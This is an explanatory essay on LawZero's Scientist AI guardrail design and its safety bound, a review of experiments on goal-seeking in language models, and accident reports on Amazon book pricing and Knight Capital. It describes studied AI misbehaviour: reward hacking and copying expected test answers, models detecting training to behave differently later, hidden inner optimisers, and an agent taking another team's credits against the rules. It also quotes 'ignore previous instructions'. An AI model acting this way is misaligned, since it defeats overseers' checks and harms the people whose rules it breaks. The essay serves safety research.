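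Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of this condition. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how it treats a Predictor. Training that rewarded Predictors for bringing about one future would fail this test, because it would have to reward different Predictors after the swap.

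They illustrate the condition with a marker on a number line. At each step the marker moves one place right or left, and the probability that it moves right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Nothing in the prior distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z)

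Suppose a Predictor had the goal of getting the marker to position 5. It would forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. It would forecast 0.75 at both 3 and −3, but the equation requires those two forecasts to add up to 1, so the condition rules this Predictor out.

However, a Predictor that steers the marker towards 0 also meets the condition, because it outputs 0.75 at −3 and 0.25 at 3, as the equation requires. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many suitable swaps exist, which they don't analyse. The posterior always meets the condition, but a half-trained Predictor almost certainly won't, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on the training process instead, though they admit that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

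### The scaffold and its guardrail

The Predictor has no way to act, so a scaffold whose rules people can inspect does the searching, planning and tool use. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. Designers have to specify the harm, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a very difficult question of values and don't try to settle.

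The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. If α is 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, because the log-odds rise by about 0.69. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.11, because the log-odds rise by only about 0.11, even though this answer adds ten times as much to the probability of harm. Designers who care about the absolute number of victims would need a lower threshold where the risk is already high.

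The comparison also assumes that giving no answer is safe. This is reasonable when the question is about pathogens, but less so when a doctor needs an answer to treat a patient. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

The scaffold also handles forecasts that change what they predict. It queries the Predictor about what would happen if a given number were published, and searches for a number that would still be accurate after publication. For the bank that fails if customers panic, failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.99 both meet this condition. The scaffold can select 0.05 because it carries less risk, and people can check the rule it used.

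### The safety bound

Training involves chance, from the initial parameters onward, so repeating it would give a different Predictor each time. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering anything. These log-odds cover the whole period of use and are calculated from the posterior P_n.

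To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The bound is

Pr(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band before any training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

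Suppose that one untrained Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and that training multiplies the dangerous share of a band by at most a thousand. After training, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band. Training also moves Predictors from bands with high loss to bands with low loss, but the overall dangerous share is still an average of the bands' shares, so it is also at most one in a million.

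| C_bad | R_shell | Bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1, which is true of every probability and so gives no protection |
| 1,000 | 1 in a thousand | 1, which again gives no protection |

The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, so it holds in all three rows. Its usefulness depends entirely on the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either directly in practice, but they give reasons to expect both to be small.

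They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt those reasons. With enough computing power, the Predictor gets so close to the posterior that it is safe if the posterior is safe. This result avoids C_bad and R_shell but applies only in the limit, which no real Predictor will reach.

### Whether harm takes many errors

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, or a few extremely large ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the Predictor would have to approve all 10,000. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

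They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has learnt that flattery is harmless. That single mistake could lead it to approve all 10,000 flattering replies. R_shell would then be at least one in a thousand instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound rules nothing out if training can multiply this share by a thousand.

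Some harms require only one error, not several coordinated ones. Lu and Bengio imagine a Predictor that estimates whether a software patch will interrupt an essential service. If it wrongly approves one bad patch, the service may go down. The bound gives little reassurance about such cases, though they are among the obvious uses of a guardrail.

### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues use geometry to support the claim that dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a Predictor answers 1,000 questions, of which 10 matter to a harmful plan, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space with one dimension per question. On average, 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on those 10 questions. If the plan works only when at least half of the total falls on them, their formula gives less than 10⁻³⁵⁰ as the share of error directions that are dangerous.

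The result depends on how many independent ways the errors can vary. A network that learns general rules doesn't make 1,000 unrelated errors. If its errors vary in only 20 independent ways, and 10 of those affect the plan, half of the Predictors meet the same standard for danger. The appendix includes the caveat that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions that leave the training loss almost unchanged. Only measurements on real networks could show which assumption about the errors is more accurate.

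The paper proposes a way to look for evidence against the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors, group those with similar loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. Finding none would prove little, because if researchers tested 3,000 randomly chosen Predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand is dangerous. To show that fewer than one in a billion is dangerous, they would need to test about three billion Predictors and have a reliable way to recognise a dangerous one.

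Bands with low loss are harder still to probe. R_shell concerns Predictors with random parameters, which in these bands means networks that happen to answer well without any training, and nobody will find one by generating networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics, which can explore very rare states, but agree that such probes can't certify safety on their own.

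### Whether training favours them

Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect C_bad to be small. No step in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for other reasons.

Some critics of pure predictors argue that the best predictor of a complicated world may contain a planner with its own goal, because planning is a general way to solve problems. AI researchers call such a planner an inner optimiser. It could predict accurately throughout training because this served its goal, then give false answers about harm when it mattered. Others reply that fitting a model to past observations gives no reason for it to develop the goal of making its predictions come true.

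Bengio and colleagues reply that their count includes every dangerous Predictor, whatever makes it dangerous. An inner optimiser would still have to make coordinated errors, and few Predictors with the same loss do. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't show that C_bad is small. If training finds networks with inner optimisers more easily than other networks that predict equally well, C_bad could be very large even though no training step rewarded the network for the consequences of its predictions. A hidden goal would also coordinate thousands of errors by giving them a common cause.

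The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers. It could still consistently underestimate one kind of harm, because that bias would be in its parameters.

The appendix suggests a more direct test of C_bad. Researchers could take Predictors with similar loss and check whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the parameter updates, helps identify the dangerous ones. If it does, C_bad may be large.

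### Whether the Predictor reports what it knows

A network may represent a fact internally and still give a different answer. The problem of getting it to report that fact is called eliciting latent knowledge. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarises the Scientist AI's approach as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

Because the rewriting separates claims from facts, users can ask the second question directly. Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer has to state its reasoning in sentences, and the Predictor has to give each sentence a probability. The probabilities in a misleading chain of reasoning would tend to be inconsistent, which training penalises. They also consider the case where the data support a theory involving a hidden malicious agent. An honest Predictor would then assign a high probability to that agent's harms,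 which would make the guardrail more cautious.

They accept that this solves only part of the problem. Some of what a network represents may not be expressible in sentences, so an inner optimiser could use it without it appearing in the Explainer's output. For that case, the argument relies on the claim that such Predictors are rare.

### What an honest Predictor can miss

Even a perfect Predictor is safe only if the posterior is safe. One problem is that many small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail lets through 1,000 answers, each raising the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01, and the increases add. The total is about 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A disaster with odds of one in a million would now have a probability of about 2 per cent, even though the guardrail worked correctly every time. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior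 is safe over the whole period of use, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers.

The posterior can also miss a danger that the data don't reveal. If no record suggests that a new chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor may give it a low probability of harm, and that Predictor would still count as safe under the theorem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about how the Predictor is meant to learn. Users of the whole system still face a trade-off, because a stricter guardrail withholds more of the useful answers.

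Bengio and colleagues leave several other sources of harm outside the argument:

- People may misuse correct answers.
- The Predictor may make honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- Attackers may write hostile questions or hide instructions in documents.
- Somebody may choose the prior or the data so that the honest answers themselves lead to harm.
- Several Predictors may interact in ways that none of them would produce alone.
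- Developers may build an agent on top of the Predictor.

The shop's wrong refund is a mistake that involves no hidden agenda. The design may help with hostile instructions because the rewriting turns "ignore previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection but haven't proved it.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting misuse by restricting what the public can ask. Users could ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make an illegal drug. This would also stop users from turning the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next. The restriction would not bind developers, who have access to the system itself.

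An agent built on the Predictor could also make the Predictor's accidental errors more dangerous, because a scaffold that searches through enough plans will find harmful ones that the Predictor wrongly approves. These errors can do damage even if they are not coordinated. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks and human approval.

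### Experiments so far

LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, which doesn't test the Predictor. The researchers altered the internal activity of ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models read a passage. They blanked out some values or added random noise, then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out values this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the missing values to detect that it is being trained. Such a model might behave differently after release, which would make good behavior in training less reassuring.

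Tests of the Scientist AI itself depend on components that LawZero is still building. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating these components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

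These products may not match the theory. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that one member of the team envisages working with companies such as Cohere to add LawZero's methods to models those companies have already built. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, though they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence. A Predictor that began as a language model would already have learnt to imitate people who write with goals in mind, so the argument that a random network is very unlikely to be dangerous would not apply to it.

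## Experiments on goal-directed behaviour in language models

Bengio and colleagues suspect that language models pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that training by reward makes this worse. This is hard to test because a model that seems to pursue a goal may only be following cues in its prompt. Researchers have put models in feedback loops, measured how hard they work at a task, offered them forbidden shortcuts, and compared versions from different stages of training.

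### Feedback loops without training

Feeding a model's answers back to it can produce something like goal-seeking, even if the model only answers questions. Two 2024 papers used this method. One of them, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), describes the other, in which Alexander Pan and others had a model repeatedly revise tweets to win more engagement, using simulated people. The tweets became more toxic, though nobody had asked for toxicity. Researchers call this effect in-context reward hacking, in which the output improves on some measure but gets worse in ways that people care about, without any change to the model's parameters.

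Pan and colleagues ran their own loop on college application essays, using GPT-3.5 as both judge and author under different prompts. The judge read an applicant's essay and a scoring guide, wrote comments and gave a score out of ten. The author then rewrote the essay to address the comments. In the second cycle, the judge read the new version along with the earlier exchange, then scored and commented again. The author rewrote the essay five times in all. The judge's scores started close to those of human readers and rose well above them. By the last rewrite, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high.

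The experiment used 23 essays in four settings, and three paid readers scored each version without seeing the other versions. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the model was able to judge the essays properly. A gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when author and judge had seen the same history, but it was not statistically significant when one had seen more of the history than the other. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. The author model doesn't need a goal of getting high scores for this to happen. It follows comments from a judge that shares its blind spots, and it gets no outside feedback.

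Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. Each model wrote a program, saw one test that the program had failed, and revised the code, up to eight times. The researchers had swapped the expected answers of two tests in every problem, so a correct program would fail both.

Suppose the problem is to double a number. A correct program turns 3 into 6 and 5 into 10, but the altered tests require 10 for 3 and 6 for 5. The model writes a correct program, then is told that the program should have returned 10 for 3. It may add a special case for 3, or decide that it misunderstood the problem. Either way, the new program is worse than the old one. In one real case, the first program passed all 16 hidden tests that the researchers used for scoring, and the revised one failed most of them.

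All the models in the main experiment did worse after revising than on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from round to round, but it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to go back and forth, fitting its program to whichever test it had seen last.

I think this is weaker evidence of goal-seeking than the name "reward hacking" suggests. For most models, 40 to 70 per cent of the errors came from reinterpreting the problem, which is a reasonable response to a failed test if the model has no reason to doubt the test. Blatant special cases were much rarer. Models do cheat more literally when a loop gives them access to more resources. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents that could browse files found stored results and copied the expected answers from them.

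### How hard models work at a task

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test separately how accurately the model estimates a block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is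 (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because its towers are compared with those its own measuring ability would allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1, mainly because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

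Newer models have long since replaced all eight, and today's agents work on much longer tasks. Even with newer models, the design would measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and not any goals of its own. A model trained to keep its answers short would score badly, although one could just as well say that it was pursuing brevity.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied goals that depend on one another. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move through a maze one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the exit in all 100 runs. The model can therefore pursue one goal purely as a means to another.

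The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. A system whose only goal was to reach the exit would have no reason to do this. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, and keys usually matter in games, so the model may have been responding to the word "key". An observer who saw only the runs with a door would have concluded that the model fetched the key purely to open the door.

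### Instrumental behaviour in single answers

He et al. (2025) created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reward are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation. The model being tested gives one answer to each of 76 written scenarios, and a second model judges whether the answer shows this behaviour. In one scenario, the AI is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model is asked for its planned actions, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

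Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran these scenarios on 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 25 per cent of scenarios after training on example answers, and in 38 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The developers then rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in this stage and ended at 12 per cent. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent between the first and last stages.

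The final drop is better supported than the peak. Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. The main judge and a second judging model agreed on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, but on 88 per cent for the last version. However, the drop may be due to a limit on response length. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so if the model had learnt to reason at greater length, some of its answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

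*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open model. Two of them had only been through pretraining, the first stage, where a model learns to predict text. Hoscilowicz added a short passage to every scenario that either encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, or forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. The table gives the share of usable answers that showed instrumental behaviour.

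| Version of Qwen3 | With the encouraging passage | With the forbidding passage |
|---|---|---|
| Small, pretrained only | 66% | 24% |
| Small, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| Small, trained for long reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| Large, pretrained only | 60% | 25% |
| Large, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| Large, trained for long reasoning | 73% | 4% |

A few added words changed the rate far more than the choice of model did. Further training made the models respond more strongly to both passages, so the pretrained-only models look safer with one passage and more dangerous with the other. Hoscilowicz didn't run the scenarios without an added passage, so we can't tell from the results which version would behave worst without one.

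### What training by reward adds

Researchers need to test a model before and after reward training to see what the training does. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using small simulated worlds where the visible score is a flawed measure of what the designers want. In the boat race, for example, the designers want the model to complete laps of a track. The model earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn them by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

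Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Before training, every size scored close to the minimum on both the visible score and a hidden score that tracked what the designers wanted. After training, the two larger models reached about 22 on the visible score in the boat race and close to 0 on the hidden one, where a model that completed laps would get about 50. Both models had found the back-and-forth trick at once, and because it raised their visible score, they never tried a lap. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward training produced the gap between the scores. That is fair for these models, but a model that can barely play cannot show such a gap, so training may have taught the models how to play as much as it gave them a motive to pursue the visible score.

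The study also tested four more capable models without training them. GPT-5-mini used the back-and-forth trick by itself, but its prompt described neither the task nor the points, so it is hard to say that it was seeking points. One larger Qwen model got the top score for not avoiding an off switch because it had mistaken the switch for something to collect. In both cases, the score alone would have given a false idea of what the model was doing.

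Reward training also made the programming models more credulous. Chen and colleagues counted 229 errors of the kind described above in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 855 after training it by reward to fix programs using test results. With wrong tests added to the training data, the count fell to 85. A second model's errors rose from 61 to 196 after reward training, but only to 119 when the wrong tests were included. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), instruction tuning and training on human ratings appeared to make models better at predicting what an automatic evaluator would accept.

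These results may not conflict with the fall that Alparslan and colleagues found, because the studies measured different things. Çağatan and Zhao, and Chen and colleagues, tested models on the kind of task that had earned the reward, and found that the models learnt to pursue the score or trust the feedback on those tasks. Alparslan and colleagues did not reward any models themselves, and their scenarios had little to do with the mathematics and code that the developers had rewarded. There is therefore good evidence that training on a flawed reward makes models pursue that reward, but much less that it makes them seek resources or survival in general.

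### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models that were current in spring 2026. They gave each model a command line and seven jobs of the kind an office might give a remote assistant. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade.

In one job, a team's cloud services will slow down unless the agent deals with a budget shortfall. The agent can scale services back, ask for an extension and record the decision. It can also take credits from another team, but this requires the finance department's approval. In one version, the official route can't succeed. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scaled back what it safely could but was still 500 credits short. It took them from another team, saying finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

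The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. The researchers varied one condition at a time, with 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
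| The same as the first, but the official route can't succeed | 37 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |

The agents used the shortcut most often when they needed it to finish the task. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used a model to help review the records of the 86 cases, and confirmed that in 83 of them the agent had taken a shortcut to finish the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first.

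This experiment is the best evidence in this section that models do things because those things are useful. But the actions were useful for a task that a user had given the agents, and the records contain no evidence that the model had a goal of its own. The jobs were simulated, with no live users. The 5.1 per cent figure is an average over conditions that the researchers chose, several of which they designed to provoke the behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents break rules in real jobs.

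### The comparisons still missing

None of the studies cited here tests the same model in the same situations both as a plain question-answerer and inside an agent loop. Alparslan and colleagues and Hoscilowicz collected single answers, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran only agents. The models, situations and scoring all differ between the 12 per cent result from the last OLMo version and the 5.1 per cent result from the agents, so the lower figure is not evidence that loops make models safer. The feedback experiments come closer, because each model's first program is a plain answer and its later ones come from the loop. But they measure the quality of the work, not what the model is trying to achieve.

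A controlled comparison could use three versions of the cloud budget scenario. In the first, the model would get all the documents in a single prompt and recommend what to do. In the second, it would find the same documents step by step and act on them. In the third, it would read everything at once and pick a single command, which a program would carry out. If only the second version led to more shortcuts, the step-by-step loop would be responsible rather than the power to act. If the official route is blocked, the single prompt would have to include that fact, because an agent in the loop could discover it by trying the route.

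Such an experiment would need about 900 independent runs of each version to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent by the usual standards of significance. Repeated runs of the same job aren't really independent.

The comparison between pretrained-only and reward-trained models is nearly as hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao avoided pretrained-only models because the small ones often produced invalid moves, and Alparslan and colleagues began with a model that had already learnt from example answers. Hoscilowicz included pretrained-only models, but they follow instructions less reliably, and some of their answers were unusable. His other versions also differ from them in several kinds of training at once. A better design would start from one pretrained model, train some copies on examples and others by reward until they were equally good at some task, and then test them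 all on neutral prompts.

### A goal, a character or a cue

An agent that takes another team's credits might have acquired a goal in training. It might also be imitating a character from its training text, such as an effective manager or a scheming computer from science fiction. Or it might be following cues in the prompt, such as wording that strongly suggests making secret plans.

Cues clearly explain much of this behaviour. Hoscilowicz cut one model's rate from 82 per cent to 3 per cent by changing a short passage, and a useless key attracted a model in a maze. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, follow-up work traced much of models' reported resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. They found something similar when they repeated the jobs in which the official route was blocked, using the two Gemini models. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in 4 of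 18 after a reminder of the rules.

Cues don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. A model that merely reacted to the mention of a shortcut should have used it about equally often in both conditions. This comparison is close to the test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which researchers change what an action achieves and check whether the system adapts.

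The same result doesn't show whether the model has a goal or is imitating someone who does. A model playing a sensible employee would also ignore a shortcut that achieved nothing. Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the job and its incentives fixed and changing the character, making the model a timid clerk in some runs and a ruthless trader in others. If the model is imitating, its behaviour should change with the character, whereas a model with its own goal should keep some preference in every role. A more expensive test would train two models on the same text, but with stories about power-seeking machines removed for the second. If the second model showed much less of the behaviour, that would be strong evidence for imitation. None of the studies cited here ran either test.

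An intrinsic goal should also appear in unrelated tasks. A model with the goal of acquiring resources for itself would take spare credits even when the user's job didn't require them. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the agents rarely used a shortcut that didn't help with the job. This is evidence against a strong general goal in these models, though a weak one could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

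Behaviour alone may not reveal a model's goals, because a model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever that served the goal. Researchers can also look for goals inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained simple programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and recovered its next few moves and a rough map of the maze it was navigating, including its position and the exit. This shows that the model represents the goal it has been given. To find an intrinsic goal this way, researchers would need to find a representation that persists when the prompt changes, and show that altering it changes what the model does.

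## Accident reports on programs that act on unchecked outputs

If someone connects a pipeline's output to an action without a check in between, the pipeline can do a lot of damage even with none of the goal-seeking that these experiments looked for. Engineers connected outputs to actions this way long before language models existed, so the best-documented accidents involve ordinary software.

### From a wrong label to a wrong payment

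For each email, the model in the shop's refund system produces some text. A script parses the text, turning it into a value the rest of the program can use. The script then treats the value as valid and pays the customer.

If the script looks for the word "refund" anywhere in the model's reply, it will pay even when the model writes "not a refund". The programmer can prevent this by accepting only replies that exactly match one of the three labels. But when the model labels the email about the missing screws "refund", the reply matches a label, so the script still pays.

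The payment can also affect the next run. Suppose the shop sends an automatic confirmation, and the customer replies, "Why did you give me a refund? I asked for screws." This reply is a new email containing the word "refund", so the script may pay the customer again unless it checks whether it has already refunded the order. The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues was a similar loop, but its output was only another essay.

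Suppose the shop gets 100,000 emails a day, the model wrongly labels 0.2 per cent of them "refund", and each wrong refund costs $40. The shop loses 200 × $40 = $8,000 a day, which may still be cheaper than paying people to read the emails. If the supplier then updates the model and the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the loss grows to $200,000 a day, and a shop that audits its refunds once a week can lose $1.4 million before anyone checks. A careless clerk couldn't lose that much, because a clerk can't read 100,000 emails a day.

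### Long chains and shared errors

Many pipelines have more steps than this. If each of fifty steps works 99 per cent of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole chain works 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or about 60 per cent. For the chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to be 99.98 per cent reliable. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the program repeats the step, the chain works about 95 per cent of the time. Without checks, the chain still produces an output in the 40 per cent of runs that go wrong, and the next program acts on it.

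This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistake on the same email. If fifty shops each train their own labeller, and each labeller has a 2 per cent chance of a bad update in any week, then on average one shop has a bad week at any time. If all fifty rent one model with the same chance of a bad update, then about once a year they each lose $1.4 million in the same week. The average loss is the same, but a payment company that serves all of them has to deal with $70 million in losses at once.

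Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of paying only if a second model agrees. If the second model made the same kind of mistake equally often but independently, both would be wrong on about one email every two or three days, compared with 200 a day for one model alone. A second copy of the same model would make nearly all the same mistakes, so it would catch almost none of them.

Using a model from another supplier should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different suppliers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines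 AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. But even two perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors on such questions, because both would be far off whenever an unlikely event happened. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the uncertainty of the events rather than a flaw the models share.

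### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for well over a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he worked out the reason for the prices after a member of his lab tried to buy a copy.

Two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using pricing programs. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

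Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round. When the lab first looked, profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook's about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93. If the prices started near $100, the programs had been raising them for about six weeks before the lab noticed. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

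Neither program had a high price as its target. The same code would have lowered the price by about 1 per cent a day if the multiplier had been 0.99 instead of 1.270589. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would have revealed no fault, because the fault arose only when the two programs responded to each other's prices.

Eisen points out that the programs had no sanity check. A maximum price or a rule that stopped the program after the price had doubled would have been enough. Checking the form of the output would not have helped, since $23,698,655.93 is a well-formed price. Eisen mentions no sale at these prices, so the mistake was easy to undo. Two programs whose factors multiplied to less than 1 could have done more damage, because the price would have fallen and somebody would probably have bought the book.

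### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in the country's listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the trouble to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted from its router. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

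In July 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch it on, they reused a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the marker ran correctly on the seven updated servers. On the eighth, they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

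Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, its system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened.

The unexplained trades collected in a Knight account with a position limit of $2 million, but no program enforced the limit. Enforcing it could have ended the episode almost at once. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. At the average rate those positions grew, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen that senior staff were watching didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

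Then the staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The fault had been limited to the eighth server, but removing the code left Power Peg on all eight, and more orders triggered it.

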